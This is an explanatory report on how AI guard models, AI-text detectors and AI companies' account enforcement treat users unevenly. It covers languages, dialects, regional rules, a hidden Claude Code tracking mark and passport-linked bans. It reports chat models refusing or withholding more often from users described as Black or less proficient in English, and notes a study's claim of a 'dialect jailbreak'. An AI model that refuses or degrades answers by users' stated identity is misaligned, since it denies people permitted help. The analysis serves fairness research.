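The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The opposing terms are β, the difficulty of the prompt in English; γ, the difficulty of the language as a whole; and τ, any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language. A prompt with a high α separates safer models from less safe ones more sharply.

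An estimated 44% of the prompts were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and between 17% and 27% for each of the other seven languages. In each comparison, English was therefore the less safe language for most prompts. English also had the highest rate of unsafe answers overall, and 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in it. These included all 16 versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older research.

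Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's low rate of unsafe answers in Bengali was another case of a model looking safe because it hadn't understood the question. Only 2.2% of the Grok answers they examined showed a failure to understand, and correcting for it changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. These results cover chat models' answers, and a guard model screening the same prompts could show a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers in low-resource languages vary more from one attempt to the next, so asking each question only once gives less reliable results in those languages.

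### Which languages get which error

The evidence that guard models miss more harm in some languages is stronger than the evidence that they produce more false positives. Both sizes of Qwen3Guard miss more harm in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in English, and the smaller one also misses more in the other eight languages. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service miss more in Shan and colleagues' Southeast Asian group as a whole.

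Guard models rarely have more false positives but no more misses in another language than in English. The older toxicity classifier had this pattern in Mandarin, Spanish, Portuguese and romanised Hindi because it used a single threshold for languages with different typical scores. A company could largely correct this.

The evidence that guard models both flag more harmless text and miss more harmful text is strongest for Thai and for Hindi in Devanagari, but it comes only from HaloGuard's results on one difficult benchmark. There is weaker evidence of the same problem for PolyGuard in Arabic. None of these tests gives a guard model's false positive rate for Bengali, Georgian or most African languages. The script someone types in may matter as much as the language. A Hindi speaker might get too many flags in Devanagari and hardly any in Latin letters, although researchers have yet to test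 one guard model on both.

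## Dialects, second-language English and Arabic posts

A guard model could have the same error rates in English and Hindi and still make more errors on some English speakers' writing than on others', because people write English in very different ways. Tests that compare languages can't reveal this because they group all English text together. Most of the evidence on differences within a language comes from other kinds of detection, which look for AI-written essays, offensive tweets or praise of terrorism.

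### Plain English and AI-text detectors

Schools use AI-text detectors to catch students who submit chatbot-written work, so a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 that American eighth-graders had written. All seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

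Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words, it is:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)]

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on. If the model gives every word a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to produce probable words, so their text has low perplexity. People with a small English vocabulary also tend to use common words. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

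To test this explanation, the Stanford researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary in the TOEFL essays and simplify the vocabulary in the American ones. The table gives the average share of essays flagged.

| Essays | Original | After ChatGPT changed the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61% | 12% (richer words) |
| American eighth grade | 5% | 57% (simpler words) |

The detectors were more likely to classify the TOEFL essays as human-written after a chatbot had edited them. People who do cheat could avoid detection in the same way. The detectors caught up to 100% of 31 college application essays that ChatGPT had written, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in literary language.

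A gap of 56 percentage points is far too large to be chance, even with so few essays. But the TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese educational forum, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that subject matter or personal writing habits can raise detector scores regardless of proficiency. The vocabulary experiment partly answers this objection, because it compared each essay with an edited version of itself. A more serious limit is that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, already an old model in 2023.

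Later tests disagree about how much more often AI-text detectors wrongly flag non-native writers. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review about medical students, gives median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones across six experiments. Turnitin, which sells a detector and has an obvious interest in the result, reported a significant gap only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most chatbot prompts are shorter than that, so Turnitin's result for longer texts doesn't apply to them.

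Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss a study in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of original scientific letters as human. Some letters were by authors the study treated as non-English-speaking, so a gap as large as the one in the TOEFL essays should have been visible. After ChatGPT polished the letters, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them. Editing that protected second-language writers in 2023 may now get them flagged. Du and Koga also object that working at an American institution doesn't make someone a native speaker. If some of the "native" authors weren't native speakers, the study could have understated a gap.

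The link between plain writing and a second language may not hold outside English. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers. A detector that relied on perplexity would therefore be more likely to flag the native speakers.

These studies show that a classifier can be nearly perfect on one group's English and wrong about most of another's. None of them suggests that a guard model, which classifies requests by whether they are harmful, would classify plain English as harmful. Researchers could test this by repeating the vocabulary experiment on a guard model, simplifying harmless prompts and counting the flags before and after. The bias would carry over more directly if an AI company treated machine-like text as a sign of an automated account, because Nino's careful, plain English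 might make her look like a bot.

### Dialect in the training labels

Native speakers can face a similar problem. African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises two 2019 studies of how classifiers treated it. Sap and colleagues found that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used collections of tweets. Models trained on those collections repeated the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or by people who described themselves as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found that classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in standard American English.

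One set of tweets may have contained more abuse, but that can't fully explain these differences in flag rates. Sap and colleagues found that annotators, the people who label the training data, were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. The tweets were the same, so some of the original labels must have reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

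Mistaken labels can also hide the bias they cause. Suppose annotators wrongly label 100 out of 1,000 harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, and 50 out of 1,000 in standard English. A classifier that copies their labels perfectly will flag harmless tweets in the dialect twice as often. But if researchers test it against labels from the same annotators, they will count all 150 mistakes as correct and report a false positive rate of zero for both groups.

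Labels also depend on who assigns them. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would wrongly flag more Black users and miss more anti-Black language. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help, and English already has more training data than any other language.

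### Newer models and dialect

The 2019 classifiers are far simpler than current guard models, for which there seem to be no published false positive rates on African American English. The closest recent evidence concerns slurs that members of a group use among themselves. When researchers introduced the HateCheck test sentences in 2021, the four systems they tested correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with such reclaimed slurs, although they handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 still flags reclaimed uses of two slurs at high rates, one of them the slur most closely associated with African American English. The model also assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses to largely the same categories of harm. Such errors matter for requests like editing song lyrics, but much less for requests like spreadsheet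 help, which rarely contain slurs in any dialect.

Chat models provide some evidence in the other direction. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two models about 2,200 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, each with an instruction to write a one-sentence response. Some versions included a short biography describing the user as Black, white or Singaporean. Others had no biography, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the biography described the user as Black rather than white. It rarely refused when only dialect suggested the user's identity.

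Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts suggest that most of the change came from leaving out the biography. Gemma gave 630 evasive answers with the Black biography, 116 with no biography and the instruction in African American English, and 95 with no biography and the instruction in standard English. African American English therefore did not reduce evasions and may have slightly increased them. Only Singaporean English, with 16 evasive answers, fits the description. Many of the evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, may also have come from confusion about an unfinished sentence.

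The researchers represented each dialect with a single instruction, which they wrote with a language model's help instead of collecting it from native speakers. The experiment therefore can't show how the models treat people who speak these dialects. It suggests, though, that stating an identity can matter more than sounding like a member of the group. Haq and Saldías cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 and two other chat models withheld information more often when a biography described the user as less proficient in English, less educated or from outside the United States. Users might therefore get worse answers by saying that their English is poor than by writing in poor English.

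Other work they cite suggests that newer models may still understand African American English badly. Filters for training data disproportionately remove the dialect, which makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were on average about 4% less accurate on texts closer to the dialect. A guard model built on such a language model could inherit its weaknesses, and might then flag too much of the dialect or, as with romanised Hindi, too little.

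### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas, and many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, hired the consultancy BSR to investigate after its Oversight Board called for an independent review. BSR studied internal data and individual cases, and concluded in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. The evidence also indicated that Meta had missed more violations in Hebrew than in Arabic.

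One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew. Suppose users post 100,000 harmless messages in each language, and a classifier with a 1% false positive rate scans only the Arabic ones. It will wrongly flag 1,000 Arabic messages and no Hebrew ones, even though it isn't biased against anyone whose posts it scans. An AI company that launched a guard model in some languages before others would create the same kind of gap.

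BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because it is less common and the reviewers who labelled the training data did not always understand it. Hebrew is more standardised, and its reviewers were more likely to know the context. The 2019 tweet classifiers had the same problem, but in a different language and with insults instead of political posts.

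Some of the burden came from the rules themselves. Meta restricts praise of organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, and BSR notes that such lists focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Because Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians could break the rule by praising their own government. When Meta removed such a post, the classifier may have worked as intended, in which case the objection is to the policy. Blocking the hashtag #AlAqsa, however, was an error. A contractor copying from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade added the hashtag to a blocklist, which hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

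BSR found no evidence that Meta had intended to discriminate. Its comparison also does not establish a gap in false positive rates, because it counts wrongful removals per user instead of per harmless post. If Arabic speakers posted twice as much about the war, they could have had twice as many wrongful removals per person at the same false positive rate. BSR had no data on how often posts in either language really broke the rules. It published no removal rates because its data on removals were not good enough for formal disclosure.

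For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against a translation of Facebook's rules, without being told that the rules were Facebook's. About 60% of the annotators saw no violation. The posts came from volunteers who answered an appeal on a researcher's own Facebook account, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of all Arabic removals that were wrong. Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine. In addition, 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian resistance groups and figures such as Hamas, and annotators may have read the rules on these subjects differently from Facebook.

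Complaints continued after the 2021 war. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, analysed 3,520 cases that users reported between January 2021 and December 2025. However, a count of complaints does not show how many harmless posts Meta left alone.

### What the 77% figure measured

The best-known number about Arabic moderation comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, passed to American regulators. News organisations and campaigners have described it in at least three ways:

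- WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* traces it to an internal document from December 2020 and reports that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time.
- MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the errors to human moderators, who flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time.
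- EFF, an American digital rights group, writes that algorithms incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

These versions differ on whether people or software made the mistakes, and on whether the posts were flagged or deleted. None of them gives the number of posts examined or specifies what the 77% is a share of. Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

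The most plausible reading is that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless, a precision of 23%. Taken literally, the other two versions describe a false positive rate of 77%, which would mean that Facebook flagged or deleted most ordinary posts in its third most common language. Users would probably have noticed. If the algorithms flagged 230 terrorist posts and 770 of a million harmless ones, 77% of the flagged posts would be harmless, but the false positive rate would be only about 0.08%.

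Even a precision of 23% would not by itself show that Arabic speakers fared worse than others, because terrorist content is rare and most flags could be wrong in every language. A comparison would need the precision for English or Hebrew, measured in the same way.

Reports of the leak also differ on appeals. According to WIRED, nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been closed by mistake. MPR News reports errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. If these are the same figure, one of the descriptions is wrong. Either way, it covers only people who appealed, who are probably more likely than others to have been wrongly penalised.

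Meta's experience is a reason to test guard models separately on Palestinian, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. It isn't a basis for predicting the results, because Facebook posts about a war differ from prompts to a chatbot, and current guard models are much more capable than the classifiers Meta used in 2021.

### Maghrebi Arabic and African languages

Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in North Africa, has less training data than standard Arabic. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025), by a company with its own model for Moroccan Arabic, notes that OpenAI's moderation model neither supported the dialect nor had been tested on it. Where labelled data exist, they may be unreliable. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistencies and bias in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili, partly because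 developers hired too few annotators who speak these languages. Translating posts for other annotators is a poor substitute, as *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of translated posts differently from native speakers.

For African languages, the evidence again includes both kinds of error. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 experts on low-resource languages, cites repeated failures to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili. *AfriHate*, which presents data labelled by native speakers of 15 African languages, also mentions posts censored because of keywords taken out of context. Neither paper gives a false positive rate for a working moderation system.

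Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, describes a Kenyan who posted in Swahili about politics and lost his TikTok account in February 2025. TikTok restored the account after he appealed but never explained the removal. In the first three months of that year, TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya and banned over 43,000 accounts. These totals don't show how many of the decisions were wrong or which languages the videos were in. Chamisa, who builds moderation tools for African languages, has a commercial interest in the problem.

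His account of a former TikTok moderator in Kenya shows how a moderation system can wrongly remove content its moderators don't understand. The moderator spoke Amharic but also received videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked obviously wrong and nobody had complained, but he took it down if many users had reported it. Such a rule lets organised groups silence their opponents. MPR News reports that Syrian journalists accused supporters of Bashar al-Assad of mass-reporting dissidents' posts.

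Strangers can't report a private conversation with a chatbot, so if an AI company's guard model can't process a prompt in Luo, the company may have little to judge the user by except their address, card and pattern of activity. Luo speakers could then lose accounts because of those signals even if the guard model had no false positives in Luo.

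## Regional rules, time zones, tool use and identity checks at AI companies

An AI company can usually see roughly where a prompt in Luo came from, even if its classifier can't understand it. Companies have a reason to check location because they don't offer their products everywhere. Most of the direct evidence on how they use location, time zones and identity documents concerns Anthropic, and much of it comes from developers who reverse-engineered its software and from users who lost their accounts.

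### Who the regional rules exclude

Anthropic's consumer terms allow people to use Claude only in line with its supported-regions policy, which lists the countries where the service is available. Russia and China are not on the list. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), an explainer from an independent Russian news outlet, summarises whom the rules exclude:

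- anyone physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered in an unsupported region and their employees, even those who work elsewhere
- companies anywhere in which people or organisations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake

In November 2026 Russian media reported the exclusion of employees abroad as new, but Meduza found that the list of countries was identical to the one from May. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect in November, also presents most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules.

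The ownership rule dates from September 2025 and applies to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, no major American AI company had made such a rule before. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

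Anthropic says it limits access by region because of legal, regulatory and security risks. It argues that governments such as China's can legally force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also wants to prevent distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, points out that distillation isn't illegal and that leading American firms do it too, but distilling Claude to copy it breaks Anthropic's terms. A user's location determines whether the regional rules allow them to use Claude, but it is much weaker evidence that they are copying it.

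On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, and it lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026). Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, adds that the order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff, and that the company took both affected models offline worldwide for 19 days. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities could hardly have complied in any other way. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that future laws could restrict service to users linked to China and require technical controls on access, as Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause*.

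The published regional rules depend on where people are and whom they work for, and don't mention citizenship. A company usually has to infer both location and employer. The table uses five invented users to show how wrong it could be if it relied on passports and prompt language.

| User | Do the published rules exclude them? | Country that passport and language suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen in Moscow | Yes | Russia |
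| Russian citizen in Wellington who works for a local firm | No | Russia |
| Georgian in Tbilisi who works for a Moscow company | Yes | Georgia |
| Canadian in Shanghai | Yes | Canada |
| Pole who works for a Chinese-owned firm in Warsaw | Yes | Poland |

A system that relied on these two signals would wrongly exclude the user in Wellington and miss the last three.

Ownership is especially hard to infer. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the Warsaw firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the firm, but it controls the holding company and therefore the firm. Anthropic wrote the rule to cover control, so the rule presumably excludes the firm, and the Polish employee may not know. Anthropic now asks some organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, which at least gives it details to look up.

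### A hidden mark in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, which can read files and run commands on a developer's computer. It normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but a developer can direct it to another server that forwards them. A company might do this to keep all its staff's requests in one place, and a reseller might do it to sell access to people without their own accounts.

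In mid-2026 a Reddit user revealed that Claude Code had been secretly checking some of these setups for links to China. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check first appeared in a version released on 2 April, and the release notes did not mention it. A developer known as Thereallo then examined a later version and published the relevant code. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) shows that the check recorded a mark only if the user had set a custom server address. Using a VPN didn't trigger it, and neither did a Chinese time zone by itself.

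When it did run, the check asked three yes-or-no questions:

- Is the computer's time zone set to Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi?
- Does the custom server's name belong to a listed domain, such as that of a Chinese company or a reseller?
- Does the server's name contain a term linked to a Chinese AI lab, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu"?

Claude Code recorded the three yes-or-no answers in the sentence that gives the model today's date. If the time zone was Chinese, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. The other two answers determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes it used in "Today's". Anthropic had also scrambled the lists of domains and lab names, so a simple text search of the program would not find them.

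Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the check and called it an experiment that began in March. He wrote that it was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove it. The check was already running more than two months before the government's June order, although Malwarebytes suggests that the order may have prompted it.

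Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic was withdrawing the check, and by 6 July Belanger described it as gone. Malwarebytes noted the next day that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what happened. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had meanwhile told employees to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026).

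### Who else would match

The time zone test looked for the names of Chinese time zones in a computer's settings. Clocks in Singapore, Manila and Perth show the same time as those in Shanghai, but their time zones have different names, so an ordinary developer in Singapore would not match.

Suppose an engineer from Chengdu works in Munich and keeps her laptop on Shanghai time because she talks to suppliers there every day. If her German employer sends all Claude Code requests through its own server, Claude Code would mark hers with a Chinese time zone, although she lives in Germany and isn't copying anything. It would do the same for a traveller whose laptop was still on Chinese time.

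The server tests could also catch legitimate users. The list of domains included "cn", so every server name ending in .cn matched, including one run by a European manufacturer with a branch in China. The search for lab names covered any part of the server's name, so a university team that compared Claude with DeepSeek could have matched by naming its server after the experiment.

The mark's value as evidence depends on what Anthropic used it to show. Suppose 10,000 developers use a custom server and a Chinese time zone. Of these, 9,000 are in China, 1,000 are elsewhere, and 100 across both groups are copying Claude for a rival lab. Inferring from the mark that a developer is in China would be right 90% of the time, while inferring that the developer is copying Claude would be right 1% of the time. The 1,000 developers outside China would also mostly share some connection to the country, since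 hardly anyone else keeps a computer on Shanghai time.

Thereallo argues that the check mostly punished normal developers with unusual but legitimate setups, because serious adversaries would adapt. That seems right about the time zone but less so about the list of resellers. Thereallo accepts that a known reseller's domain is a useful signal, and the domain doesn't indicate a developer's nationality. Anthropic could have kept that test and dropped the time zone, at least for finding resellers.

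The secrecy made any mistakes harder to correct. The engineer in Munich could not have explained her time zone to Anthropic, because she wouldn't have known it had been noticed. Nobody outside the company knows how many people Claude Code marked, or whether Anthropic suspended anyone because of a mark.

### Russian passports and suspended accounts

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, and that signs of access from an unsupported region or of unauthorised resale can prompt a check. The outside firm Persona collects a photo of the user's ID and sometimes a selfie. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" but does not list the exceptions on its help page.

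In early October, users in Russia began to report losing their accounts. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) mentions the head of e-commerce at Yandex, a Russian internet company, and a subscriber who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic's published rules exclude people in Russia and employees of Russian companies, so these suspensions look like ordinary enforcement. If the subscriber was in Russia the whole time, Anthropic failed to detect it for more than a year.

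Later complaints came from Russians in other countries. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used a paid account for work and personal projects. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list. When Anthropic asked for identification, the subscriber uploaded a Russian passport and immediately lost the account, two days after a subscription payment. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

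One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter didn't specify the violation. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that nobody has independently confirmed the letter's authenticity, that no verified evidence shows nationality alone to be the cause, and that Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints by 30 October. No later reply seems to have appeared. According to EconoTimes, the company had released no totals by 12 November for identity checks or the closures that followed them.

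Anthropic's published explanations do little to clarify the reason for a ban. Its help page, in what appears to be the later version, no longer lists sign-ups from an unsupported location as a reason and gives only repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service as examples. The letter refers to the usage policy, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the updated policy as barring use in unsupported regions. A "violation" could therefore mean that Anthropic suspected misuse or only that it thought the user was in Russia.

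### What might explain the suspensions

An unpublished rule against Russian citizens would explain why the accounts closed straight after the upload. A blanket rule for all unsupported countries is unlikely, because some users passed verification with Chinese passports and kept their accounts. Others passed but lost access later, including one whom Anthropic approved on 31 October and cut off after a second review on 12 November. Anthropic could still treat Russian passports differently from Chinese ones.

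Anthropic may instead have used the passport as evidence of where the user lives, which would be a poor inference. Suppose it asks 100 Russian-speaking VPN users for identification. All 100 hold Russian passports, but 80 are in Russia and 20 live abroad. Seeing the passports doesn't change the 80% chance that any one of them is in Russia. If Anthropic treated the passports as confirmation and closed all 100 accounts, it would wrongly exclude the 20 people abroad. A residence permit would tell the two groups apart. Users quoted by Meduza say the suspensions affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit elsewhere. This fits the explanation, although the subscriber in New Zealand did have a visa.

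The passport may also have made no difference. Anthropic doesn't ask everyone for identification, so it may already suspect the people it asks, and verification may only be the last step before a decision. If the letter is genuine and the account closed at once, reviewers probably examined the signals before the user uploaded anything. Several of those signals may have had a single cause, such as a move from Moscow to Tbilisi.

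Some of the users may have been ineligible because of their jobs. The rules exclude a programmer in Yerevan who works remotely for a Russian company, even if Armenia is on the list and the programmer has broken no other rule. The complaints Meduza describes don't show who employed these users.

Anthropic has a financial reason not to turn away customers needlessly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the company warned investors stricter enforcement could slow its growth. This makes Anthropic less likely to deliberately remove harmless subscribers, but it could still draw careless conclusions from a subscriber's passport.

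The number of complaints doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because someone who shows a Russian passport and keeps their account has little reason to post about it on Reddit. The complaints are fairly good evidence that Russians in supported countries have lost accounts after verification, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the same users would have kept their accounts with a French passport.

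### Security tools, resellers and heavy use

A user's tools can look suspicious in any country. The programs Nino uses to test a client's server are often the ones an intruder would use to break in. Automated requests and heavy use can also make an account look suspicious, because both are typical of large-scale copying.

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign lasted 45 days, so the average account had about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day, which is unremarkable for a single account. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language history of Claude bans, gives figures for an earlier campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and other companies. Those figures average about 670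 exchanges per account.

A developer can easily have 26 exchanges with Claude in a morning. Some of the fraudulent accounts may have been far busier than average, but a limit low enough to catch the average one would also flag many ordinary programmers. To find the less busy ones, Anthropic has to work out which accounts belong together, despite the problems with shared addresses and borrowed cards.

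Resale could make tool use vary by region, because people who can't afford a subscription, or can't pay for one with a local card, have more reason to buy access from someone else. Belanger cites a Washington Post finding that unauthorised sellers offer subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. If the student in Dhaka bought one from a seller who had divided a single account among 20 customers, Anthropic would see an account active day and night, with 20 people's requests in several languages. Anthropic would be right to flag the account, since the seller has broken its rules. But the student, who may have thought she was buying an ordinary subscription, would lose her access and what she paid for it.

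Services that openly resell access also face new checks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI announced that on 20 November 2026 it would start screening services that give users direct access to its models. If a small local service fails, its customers could lose their access through it, even if OpenAI has no complaint about any of them.

Other tool use may also vary between countries. Freelance security testing could be more common where it pays well compared with local jobs, and unattended scripts where many people work for foreign software companies. If so, giving these uses the same weight everywhere would produce the same kind of gap as the invented service's rule about prompts in other languages. AI companies could check this in their own logs.

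### Prompt language and working hours

Some users change how they write because they believe Anthropic is watching for their language. 袁 describes someone in mainland China who at first dared to write to Claude only in English, then gradually switched to Chinese. After more than a year, Anthropic closed the account, saying the user appeared to be under 18. The regional rules excluded the user anyway, so the ban was correct even if the stated reason was wrong. Nothing in the case suggests that writing in Chinese contributed to the ban.

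Chinese text would be a poor sign that regional rules exclude a user, because millions of people write Chinese in Singapore, Malaysia and North America. According to 袁, Claude now has an interface in both simplified and traditional Chinese and accepts UnionPay, a Chinese card network. A company that treated Chinese text or a UnionPay card as suspicious would risk flagging the customers it added these features for.

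The hours at which an account is active can also hint at where its user lives, but unlike a computer's time zone setting, they don't include a place name. Activity from nine to six Beijing time fits office hours in Singapore, Manila and Perth equally well. If the student in Dhaka works from nine to six local time, seven of those nine hours fall within the Beijing working day.

Working hours are more useful for checking a suspicion than for finding suspects. If investigators have already linked 50 accounts through stolen cards and nearly identical prompts, it helps to know that all 50 are inactive after 6 p.m. Beijing time and throughout China's national holiday in October. But the same clue would be useless for searching millions of accounts. Nairobi and Moscow share a time zone, so a system that looked for Russian office hours would also flag every Kenyan who uses Claude at work.

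## From score to ban: thresholds, human review and appeals

An AI company does no harm just by noticing that a Kenyan user happens to keep Moscow office hours. Any harm to the user depends on how the company responds.

### What a false flag costs

A refused prompt is usually the least harmful mistake, because Nino can reword her question or look up the answer elsewhere. A rate limit hardly matters unless the user has urgent work, such as a software release the next day. An identity check takes a few minutes for someone with an accepted passport, but someone without one may lose their account. Some Russians abroad say they lost their accounts right after such a check.

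A ban can also cut users off from work stored in their accounts. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a computer science student describes losing access to code debugging, discussions of papers and experiment notes. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but may limit the export depending on the violation. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing.

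If a wrongful refusal wastes one minute of a user's time and a wrongful ban wastes 40 hours, one ban does as much damage as 2,400 refusals. A company should therefore require much stronger evidence for a ban than for a refusal. Staged penalties allow this, and give innocent users a chance to object before they lose anything important. Anthropic warns users whose prompts it believes break its policy, and gives them an address to write to if they think the warning is mistaken. But a warning is of little use to people who can't change what triggered it, such as users a classifier flags for writing in Hindi rather than for their topics.

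### Three flags in 200 prompts

Companies often reserve harsher penalties for repeated violations, which sounds lenient but can greatly widen a gap between groups. Suppose a service bans anyone who collects three flags, and a user sends n harmless prompts, each with a probability p of a false flag. The chance of a ban is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2]p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

The three subtracted terms are the chances of getting no flags, exactly one and exactly two. For 200 harmless prompts, the formula and its shorter versions for one or two flags give these results:

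| Flags collected | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 63% | 3.5 |
| At least two | 1.7% | 26% | 15 |
| At least three | 0.11% | 8.0% | 70 |

Out of 10,000 legitimate users in each group, the service would ban about 11 in one group and 800 in the other. A fivefold difference per prompt becomes a seventyfold difference per account, for the same reason that the two-of-three rule widened the gap between regions. The two per-prompt rates are assumed, because no AI company has published its rates by language.

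If flags never expire, heavy users in either group will eventually collect enough to be banned. After 1,000 harmless prompts, the chance of a ban is 8% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one. Counting only recent flags would help, as would measuring flags as a share of all prompts.

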